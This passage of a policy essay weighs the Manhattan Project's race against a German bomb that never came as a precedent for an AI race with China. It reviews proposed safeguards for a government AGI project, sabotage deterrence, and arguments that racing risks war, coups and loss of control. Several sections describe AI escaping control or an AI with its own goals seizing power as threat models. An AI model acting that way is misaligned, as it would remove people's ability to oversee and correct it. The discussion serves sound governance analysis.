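He compares this with a recollection by James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron. In the spring of 1941 Chadwick realised that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", because others would soon have the same ideas and some country would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he told an interviewer that he had taken them every night since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

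Chadwick's argument resembles the memorandum's, but it holds up better against what the Allies learned about Germany. Frisch and Peierls were worried only about Germany, so a reliable report that it had given up could have relieved them. The same report would not have relieved Chadwick, who worried that someone would build a bomb sooner or later, and the Soviet test of 1949 suggests that he was right. Even so, the belief that someone will eventually build a weapon justifies building it quickly only if being first protects you.

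AI developers often sound more like Chadwick. In 2015 Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI to Elon Musk, in an email made public years later in their lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing down AI systems that improve themselves would be good, but that if this let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically", everyone might be less safe, as Olson reports. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* describes the companies in general as reasoning that someone will get there anyway, so it had better be the responsible one.

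The German precedent is relevant to the claim that China's government is running a crash programme. It is not much use against the same reasoning when the companies apply it to one another, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell competing models and announce their plans, so each knows the others are trying. People in the industry sometimes move from the claim about companies to the claim about China without saying so, and good evidence of a race between companies in California then seems to prove a race between states.

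### When a possible rival is enough

Frisch and Peierls were content with a possibility, but a possibility can be an even chance or one in a million. The calculation below shows how much this difference matters. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for 1940 or for AI.

Let p be the chance that the rival has a serious programme, and L the loss if the rival gets there first. Racing may avert only part of that loss, so let s be the share it averts. Let C be the cost of racing, which the country pays whether or not the rival exists. A country that does not race faces an expected loss of p × L. A country that races faces p × (1 − s) × L, plus C. Racing is the better choice when it saves more than it costs, which means when

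p × s × L > C

Suppose that losing would do 100 units of harm, racing would avert half of that, and the race itself would do 5 units of harm. The country should then race only if the chance of a serious rival programme is above 0.1. At a chance of 0.3, racing averts 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units on average, well above 5. At 0.02, it averts only 1 unit.

Racing can be the right choice even when the chance of a serious rival is only three in ten. A government that correctly races at those odds will usually find out afterwards that it had no serious rival. One such race, or even several, therefore does not show that the decision was badly reasoned. Critics would have to show that the evidence at the time made a serious rival too unlikely to justify racing, or that the downsides of racing were greater than anyone admitted.

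They can try to do the first by looking at how often such alarms have been false. Besides the bomb and the missile gap, there was a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500, while the Soviet Union had about 30 of its main new type in 1956 and made only 93 in total. Three false alarms in twenty years is a bad record, but critics have picked these cases because they were false. Many American officials also made the opposite mistake, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came. A fair count would include the alarms that proved true, and nobody seems to have made one.

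Whether the wartime decision was justified depends on the date. In 1940 and 1941 it was reasonable to estimate a substantial chance of a German bomb programme, because the German Army was running the uranium research. By August 1942 the German journals had given Peierls and Fuchs less cause for alarm, but a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance probably justified continuing. The Bulletin dates its concession to 1942, but the evidence would better support a date of 1940 or 1941.

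The calculation also helps explain why Einstein's letter is easy to defend. If a small research effort costs 0.5 and would avert three-tenths of the loss, even a chance of 0.02 is enough to justify it, since the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.3 × 100, or 0.6. A crash programme needs much better evidence than such cheap preparation does. People who cite the letter as a precedent for spending billions on AI tend to forget how little Einstein asked for.

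Critics of the AI companies often dispute the other terms. Olson asks why an intelligence explosion would make everyone safer because it happened first at Anthropic, which is in effect asking whether s is much above zero. For the atomic bomb there was a fair answer, because a country with its own bomb could threaten to retaliate. It is much less clear what the second country to build superintelligence could threaten, or whether the first could control what it had built. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, tells Olson that he doubts the intelligence explosion is as real as the companies think. If he is right, L is smaller.

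The cost, C, is the term people most easily get wrong. At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American national income, money that could have gone to other weapons. The critics also count the decades in which the world has lived with nuclear weapons. Even a judgment based only on what people knew in 1942 should include whatever part of this they foresaw, and Szilard's remark to Fermi shows that he foresaw much of it. C may outweigh any benefit if it includes a risk of catastrophe from the technology itself. The physicist Arthur Compton thought in 1942 that Nazi rule would be better than a bomb with any chance of igniting the atmosphere.

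### Whether racing creates the rival

Critics have another answer that does not depend on guessing p. Racing can create a rival or speed up a slow one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that without the American crash program, the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built a bomb so quickly. If so, the Allied race against Germany, which was not racing, helped the Soviet Union build a bomb.

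Suppose that racing raises the chance of a new rival programme by 0.2, and that such a programme would do 60 units of harm. This adds 12 units to the expected loss from racing, bringing it to 17. That exceeds the 15 units that racing saved in the earlier example, even though the chance of a serious rival is still 0.3.

The Soviet record gives this argument a good deal of support, mostly because of when the Soviet Union began to race rather than because of what its spies stole. Soviet physicists worked on fission from 1939. Spies told Moscow about the British bomb work in 1941, and Flyorov, a physicist who had noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, wrote to Stalin in 1942. Stalin approved only a modest laboratory, which Igor Kurchatov led from 1943. The Soviet leadership knew for nearly four years that its allies were working on a bomb, but Stalin ordered a crash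 programme only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

The timing alone does not show that the American bomb led the Soviet Union to expand its programme. The war in Europe left the Soviet Union with few resources to spare until May 1945, so its end would have made a larger programme possible in any case. Still, it seems unlikely that a ruined country would have put so much into an untested weapon so soon if nobody else had built one.

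Theft probably mattered less than the critics suggest. The first Soviet bomb was a copy, but in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a better one of its own design. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, estimated that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that theft saved it two or three years at most. Kurchatov is also said to have thought that the uranium Soviet troops found in Germany saved him about a year, in which case the unfinished German project helped the Soviet one.

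Older claims about spying went further. In 1951 Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for passing atomic secrets. He told them that they had given Russia the bomb "years before our best scientists predicted", in a speech quoted in Berlinski's *A Reactor in Every Kitchen*. Kaufman was justifying a death sentence, and he also blamed the couple for the Korean War, so his words are poor evidence of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. Even he assumed that it would have got the bomb eventually.

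Some critics estimate that the American sprint brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. They reason that Congress would hardly have paid for such a project in peacetime, and that other countries would have had no American bomb to copy or fear. If the first bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953, they argue, an agreement to control nuclear weapons might have had a better chance than the failed American plan of 1946. This is possible, but the guess about an agreement depends on the guess about timing. The physics was public from 1939, and without the Manhattan Project the Soviet Union might have built the first bomb, with no other power able to answer it.

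The American missile build-up of the early 1960s fits the argument better in one way, since the Soviet Union had few missiles then and a much larger force by the end of the decade. Critics also blame a speech of 21 October 1961, in which a senior defence official revealed that the United States was far ahead. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, but Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, so it cannot have been a response to the speech. The humiliation may have made him more willing to put missiles in Cuba the next year, a link that is more plausible but harder to prove.

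Biological weapons are a difficult case for anyone who thinks that restraint is safe. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet leadership assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not grasp its size until a scientist defected in 1989. The Soviets were racing a rival that had stopped, so American racing cannot have caused their programme, but American restraint did not prevent it because Moscow did not believe in it.

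In AI the clearest examples so far are companies. OpenAI's founders started it partly to keep Google from reaching advanced AI first. In 2021, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to take safety more seriously. Each group thought a careful developer should be at the front, and each added a competitor that the existing companies had to keep up with. Chinese companies also released chatbots within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, although no government project had announced a race with them.

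## Proposals to check the rival's progress and to stop if there is no race

Critics of the wartime race usually conclude that a government should not start a crash programme without good evidence of a rival. A more modest response is to accept that the United States may start one anyway and to build checks into it. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took this approach in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about a scenario in which the US government had brought AGI development under its direct control. She did not take a position on whether it should.

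### An intelligence body for the project

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the incautious development of the bomb largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She thinks these errors led the project to tolerate more risk, for example by accepting a small chance of igniting the atmosphere at Trinity, the first atomic test. An AGI project that wrongly believed it was in a race, or that the race was closer than it was, could take similar risks.

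The Trinity example does not fit well. Physicists first worried about igniting the atmosphere in 1942, when a German bomb still seemed possible, but the test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the people in charge had a correct estimate of the German programme, and they went ahead anyway. Most estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb were too late.

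Hastings-Woodhouse's modern example is the full release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which commentators called a "Sputnik moment" and which was followed by a sharp fall in American technology shares. She cites a later analysis by Dario Amodei suggesting that anyone who extrapolated existing trends could have predicted R1's performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter export controls, so his analysis is hardly neutral. She also notes doubts about the low training cost that DeepSeek reported, and says several analysts saw the episode as a reason to tighten export controls rather than speed up American work. If Amodei was right, people overreacted to a real Chinese advance, which is a smaller mistake than imagining a programme that did not exist.

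Her remedy is a separate body, perhaps an office in the Defense Department, that would estimate how close China was to AGI. It would track the electricity data centres draw from the grid, chip smuggling, the effect of export controls, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It would also write detailed plans for crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of war. She wants it kept strictly apart from the teams building AGI, because they could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

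This body is the fifth of seven safeguards in her summary and the sixth in her main text. The others are:

- rules for reporting dangerous capabilities
- emergency pauses
- a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid key steps
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on letting AI systems do the research

Any technician could halt a training run at once, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before each new stage, such as giving a model access to more systems, the engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

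All these provisions for slowing the project respond to danger from the AI itself. The design doesn't require the project to slow down or stop if the intelligence body reports that China is not trying to build AGI. The crisis plans cover what to do if China is on the verge of AGI, but not if it has given up or never started. The president could order a halt in response to such a report, but the board could not act on it, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful.

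She could reply that a project that obeyed its safety rules would not need this rule. She expects those rules to delay AGI, because nobody can yet show convincingly that a very advanced model is safe. But she also expects fear of being overtaken to tempt the project's leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe. A report that China was not racing would remove that excuse, but nobody would be obliged to act on it. The Allies were in roughly that position in 1944, when they had evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb but no obligation to stop.

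### How the Allies took the news

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that the Germans knew what he knew. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. It could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for someone working on a secret weapon, and it saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need.

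In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wrote that reports of German uranium stocks and of early interest among German scientists "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the possibility. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in one. Even after Alsos found its evidence at Strasbourg in November, Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized Germany's laboratories and scientists.

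By then the purpose of the bomb had changed. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a counter-threat to a German one, but the Allies were now preparing to use it on a country that could not retaliate with one.

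### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Germany would make one first. He later told Arjun Makhijani, a researcher on nuclear weapons, that the scientists never had any idea the bomb would be used against Japan, because they were always worried about Heisenberg and his colleagues.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944, and the size of the American effort soon made him doubt that Germany could match it in wartime. In remarks printed in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed because he could not rule out a German short cut. In 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he recalled Chadwick telling him in October 1944 that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

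*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, gives two further reasons. Over dinner in March 1944, Groves had remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Bohr had also talked to Rotblat about the danger of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat did not vouch for Groves's exact words, and in 1989 he remembered Groves describing subduing the Soviets as only one purpose of the project. But Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy.

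Rotblat also described why his colleagues stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct, and they said they would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and most scientists were content to let others decide. He was writing forty years later about people who had chosen differently from him, so his proportions are little more than impressions. Only the reason about Japan involved an enemy, and news about Germany could hardly have changed the minds of those who gave the other reasons.

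*The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* contrasts its subject with Robert Wilson, a division head at Los Alamos who had qualms but stayed to the end. Wilson recalled Oppenheimer making another argument, that governments were about to found the United Nations and needed to know that such a weapon existed.

Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. His colleagues could hardly follow his example, because they did not know his reason. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland and give the Soviets the secrets of the bomb. He showed that its dates were impossible, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to explain why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was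 worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. According to the Nuclear Museum, the spying accusation kept him from re-entering the United States until 1964.

### Gwern Branwen's question

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, asked in November 2024 what the winner of an AI race would do next. Larks (2024) reposted his argument in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern thought that the United States could well beat China to AGI because China was not racing. But he argued that the first AGI would show other governments that AGI was possible, and that they could copy or steal much of it, so the lead might last a year or two.

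*'Winning' AI Arms Races* lists what the winner might do before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes, license its AGI to China, or just enjoy rapid economic growth. The paper challenges supporters of a race to say which they would choose and why they expect a government to go through with it. It rejects asking the AGI for a plan as an answer, because the AGI might offer only plans that the government had already refused to carry out.

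Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves whether to stop once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious programme. He calls the claim that America had to beat Hitler to the bomb "an outright propaganda lie" by that point. The charge is too broad, since Stimson had already spoken of the race with Germany in the past tense when he briefed Congress in June 1944. It is fairer as a description of what security officers let the scientists at Los Alamos hear.

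In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the scientific side of the project with him, told Stimson that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. They proposed an international body through which countries would share their research. Their forecast was accurate, as the Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after Trinity. Their advice changed little, because the project could continue without anyone answering it.

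Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same question one of her priorities. She wants the project's leaders to plan from the start how they would use a decisive strategic advantage without violence, without taking away their rivals' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation, and to be willing to turn to diplomacy if that proves impossible. Aschenbrenner proposed that once America's lead was beyond doubt, the United States should offer China a deal that included a share of the peaceful benefits. His plan depends on a lead long enough for China to believe that it has lost, and Gwern doubts that the lead would last.

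### Whether a stopping rule could hold

Neither Hastings-Woodhouse nor Gwern proposes a rule that would end the project if there turned out to be no rival. Such a rule follows naturally from the German-bomb precedent, because a project started only to beat a rival has no purpose without one.

In 1944 Groves was both building the bomb and judging the German threat, using an intelligence group he had appointed. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate body would remove that conflict of interest. But British intelligence was also independent of Groves, and he carried on even though it had judged the threat correctly about a year before Alsos did. An office in the Defense Department might be even weaker if the department also owned the AGI project. A body that reported to Congress would be a better choice, because Congress could refuse to fund the project.

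The rule would also need a standard of evidence. Groves wanted an explanation for every sign of German interest, which the Allies could get only by occupying Germany. A government that applied this standard to China would never stop. Stopping too easily is also a risk, as the German Army's misjudgement of the Americans in 1942 showed. In principle, a government would stop when the chance of a serious rival no longer justifies the cost of racing, that is, when p × s × L no longer exceeds C.

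That chance is harder to estimate for AI than it was for the bomb. Writing about treaty verification, Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Grid data can show roughly how much computing power China has, but not what its government has decided to do with it.

In the thread he started, Gwern relied on the physicist Stephen Hsu, a long-time China hawk, and took his description of Chinese science as a sign that China was not racing. One reply to the repost quoted Hsu at length to show that he had also reported national plans to build data centres and produce the chips for them, and a "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind. Both readings could be right, because a country can intend to keep up without running a crash programme. The rule would have to specify whether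 such a country counts as a rival.

Even a clear finding that there is no race might not stop the work. In 1945 the Allies were still fighting Japan, and they had spent heavily on a weapon that was nearly finished. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed after costing about two billion dollars. He suggested a review by outside scientists because he was worried that the bomb might not work, not because he questioned whether it was still needed.

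People who work on AI have far more money at stake than the scientists at Los Alamos did. When Anthropic went public in 2026, its founders and employees together held 433 billion dollars at the end of the first day of trading, Common Dreams reported. Jacob Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Like Rotblat's colleagues, AI developers have reasons to continue that do not depend on a rival. NDTV lists the beliefs that the benefits outweigh the risks and that nobody can learn to make AI safe without building it.

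Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse had noted in 2025 that the company's policy already let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. She thinks a government project could keep to its limits more easily because it would not have to compete with other American developers. That is probably true, but the project could still cite competition with China, and later with another country, as a reason to loosen its limits.

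A rule would be more likely to work if the project stopped by default. Congress could fund it for a fixed period and renew it only if an outside body certified that a named rival had a serious programme. Under such a rule, supporters of the Manhattan Project could have replaced Germany with Japan only by winning a new vote. In 1945, with American soldiers dying in the Pacific, they would have won it easily. But the change of purpose would have been on the record, and scientists who had joined to stop Hitler could have decided whether to stay. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let staff dissent anonymously through a representative, who would take their case to a panel from outside their chain of command. Rotblat had no such procedure, though she designed it for complaints about safety and his was about the purpose of the work.

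## Arguments against racing even a real rival

A rule for stopping the project helps only if the rival turns out not to be racing. Since late 2024, several critics have argued that a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States even if China were a serious competitor, and that both countries would do better to avoid one. The German bomb hardly matters to this argument, because it would hold just as well if Heisenberg had been a year away from a weapon.

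### The assumptions behind the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the advocates' premises and try to show that they count against racing. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think AI would have to improve very fast for this to happen, because otherwise other states could build their own systems and keep up. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at its rival's mercy. The second premise is that governments are reasonably rational, value their survival above everything else, and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

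They do not argue for either premise. Their argument does not apply to someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, but on that view there is also no endpoint to race toward.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman draw from the premises is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It could limit the attack to hacking or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. The players did not face the consequences of a real war, so the game is weak evidence of what a government would do.

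They see only three ways for the United States to race without provoking an attack. China might not yet have grasped what was at stake, the United States might hide its progress, or China might think it could win. They reject the first because China would not be racing if it had not grasped the stakes, so the United States would have no reason to race either. They think the second is unlikely because a project would need so much electricity, construction and staff that it would be hard to hide. The third requires a race so close that the United States would have no lead to give up for safety work.

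Critics of racing are too quick to reject the aim of leading a rival that does not yet grasp what AGI would mean. An advocate can reasonably want such a lead. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted America to be well ahead by the time China's leaders understood. But the lead is safe only until the rival notices, and a public vote in Congress to fund a Manhattan Project would probably alert it.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of every other army and AI system, leaving its engineers little time to check whether the methods that controlled weaker versions still worked.

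The last danger is a coup at home, which would be much easier because whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and other Americans. This is awkward for advocates, who usually say that America must win to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. They can answer that a government project would at least have a legal chain of command, but that does more to address the fear that a company would use superintelligence to seize power than the fear that a president would.

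Katzke and Futerman's argument does not involve Germany. Their paper mentions the Nazis only once, in Compton's remark that living under them would be better than risking the end of mankind. They call his position extreme and say they do not need it, because ordinary national self-interest is enough for their case.

### Whether both sides could hold back

Many advocates accept that a race would be dangerous but think it is inevitable. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each player most wants both to cooperate and defects only for fear that the other will.

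In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is the only reading of their payoff table that fits their text. Suppose one country thinks the other will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, about 11 percent. That is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

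The result depends heavily on the values of 10 and 2. Someone who is confident that engineers could control a superintelligence, and that China would not attack, would value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. The American government sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. Such a government would build it, so their case for cooperation depends on the United States being able to lower the 20 percent.

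Katzke and Futerman look to an agreement with inspections. Inspectors must learn enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. This is easier when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition and that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because it does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it.

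The point about the economy is convincing, but the one about data centres is less so. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. The companies with the most advanced models also sell them to the public, so a civilian AI project and an attempt at superintelligence can look much the same. The two governments could instead limit the size of every training run, whatever its purpose. But that would also restrict civilian projects in both countries, and better algorithms might eventually let a small training run do what once took a large one.

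### The threat of sabotage

Fear of attack is also central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain control of the world. It could begin with hidden interference, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

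*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME, makes the same case. It argues that if China were about to build superintelligence, the United States might well threaten its data centres, so Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to threaten American ones in the reverse situation. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks called an American "AI Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence "ill-advised". He also told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that neither the United States nor China can count on a substantial lead.

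The original Manhattan Project was at little risk of German attack, because Germany knew little about it and had no aircraft that could bomb Tennessee or New Mexico and return. Its secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, then an ally, which used what its spies learned to catch up. An AI project would face a rival with skilled hackers and nuclear missiles, and its buildings would be hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman add that good security would not solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by spying has more reason to attack.

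The war does offer an example of sabotage, though the Allies carried it out. Norwegian agents trained in Britain damaged the heavy-water plant in Norway in February 1943, and American bombers hit it that November. In February 1944 agents sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians. By then British intelligence no longer expected a German bomb. A government that fears superintelligence could make the same mistake and attack a project that was never going to produce it.

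Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a monopoly invites attack, without relying on the fear of a German bomb. They cite the Manhattan Project as an example of the drive to be first, and they mention the limit that Compton set on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which was about three chances in a million according to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. They date the limit to after Germany's defeat, but Compton more likely set it earlier, since his remark about Nazi rule makes sense only if Germany could still win.

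Other critics of an AI race doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace for long. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that destroying large data centres would not stop the research that makes smaller ones sufficient. If the projects learned to defend themselves against hackers, governments could threaten them only with missiles, and one might fire at a building after wrongly concluding that a rival was training a dangerous system there. The threat also works only on governments that already believe in it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that security at each project would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a great power in.

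Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by repeating that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a working system of deterrence. The critics have the stronger argument about stability. But even an unstable threat of sabotage endangers any country that races, and that danger is enough to support the case against racing.

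### What could go wrong for the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that winning would not end the danger. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad:

- An AI with goals of its own takes power.
- A person or group uses an obedient AI to take power.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from building advanced AI.
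- Rapid change damages one part of society after another until they fail together.
- Competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they are no longer in charge.

Many advocates of racing expect researchers to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI to do what its users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only the first danger. The other dangers require laws, treaties and institutions, which take years to build. They also argue that racing makes the technical research less useful. Much of it consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a bad test result does little good if competition keeps developers from stopping. And if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

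The advocates reasonably reply to the last point that a slower pace could slow safety work too, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and the models may also do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work but not of political agreements.

They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as advocates expect. To dominate a rival, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead in AI rather than one, and a lead that large is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. This is a good argument against expecting much from a race, but it also weakens their argument about war. If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, a rival has less reason to attack, unless it wrongly believes that one is possible.

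Their payoff tables are meant to show how these arguments change the choice of whether to race. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower joint racing to 1 to reflect the dangers, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Finally, they lower racing alone to 3 because the advantage may be smaller than advocates think, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

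That is true only in the strictest sense. With these numbers, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Restraint becomes attractive only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to include the benefits of cooperation. Even then, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the order alone is enough to show that, in their model, the dangers of racing do not justify restraint without the gains from cooperation.

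Barnett and Scher come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built in the near future to lead to human extinction by default. They list seven things an American national project would have to do:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome technical limits
- avoid building an AI that escapes control
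- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent a seizure of power at home

If, for illustration, a project had an 80 percent chance of managing each of these seven, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 21 percent chance of managing them all. A project likely to manage each one could therefore still be unlikely to manage all seven, though the chances would not really be independent, since a long lead would also leave more time for safety.

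Barnett and Scher rate a national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in (a bad regime that nobody can remove), but low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious people. They rate the present system of lightly regulated companies as equally risky for loss of control, riskier for misuse, and less risky for war and lock-in. They prefer that countries first build the means to halt AI development together and then use them. Their summary of the national project refers to Aschenbrenner and Amodei but not to wartime Germany.

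### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner's best answer to the fear of losing control of AI was that a country with a healthy lead could pause to fix problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) rebut this answer in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are that a rival overtakes the United States, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI altogether. The first two also arose in earlier arms races, but the third is new.

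They object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unbearable losses. The plan also assumes the United States would want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

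Rendall and colleagues do not mention wartime Germany, but the Manhattan Project supports their last point. By the summer of 1945 the project was several years ahead of any other country. Its leaders hurried to test the bomb around the opening of the Potsdam conference, where President Truman was to meet Stalin, and did not use their lead to reconsider the risks. One wartime case is thin evidence of how governments use a lead.

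Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also worry that both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, because governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot measure an AI's abilities in the same way.

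### Adding the danger to the sum

The earlier calculation can show how much these dangers matter. Racing was the better choice when p × s × L exceeded C, where p is the chance of a serious rival, s is the share of the loss that racing averts, L is the loss and C is the cost of racing. With p = 0.3, s = 0.5 and L = 100, racing averted an expected loss of 15 at a cost of 5.

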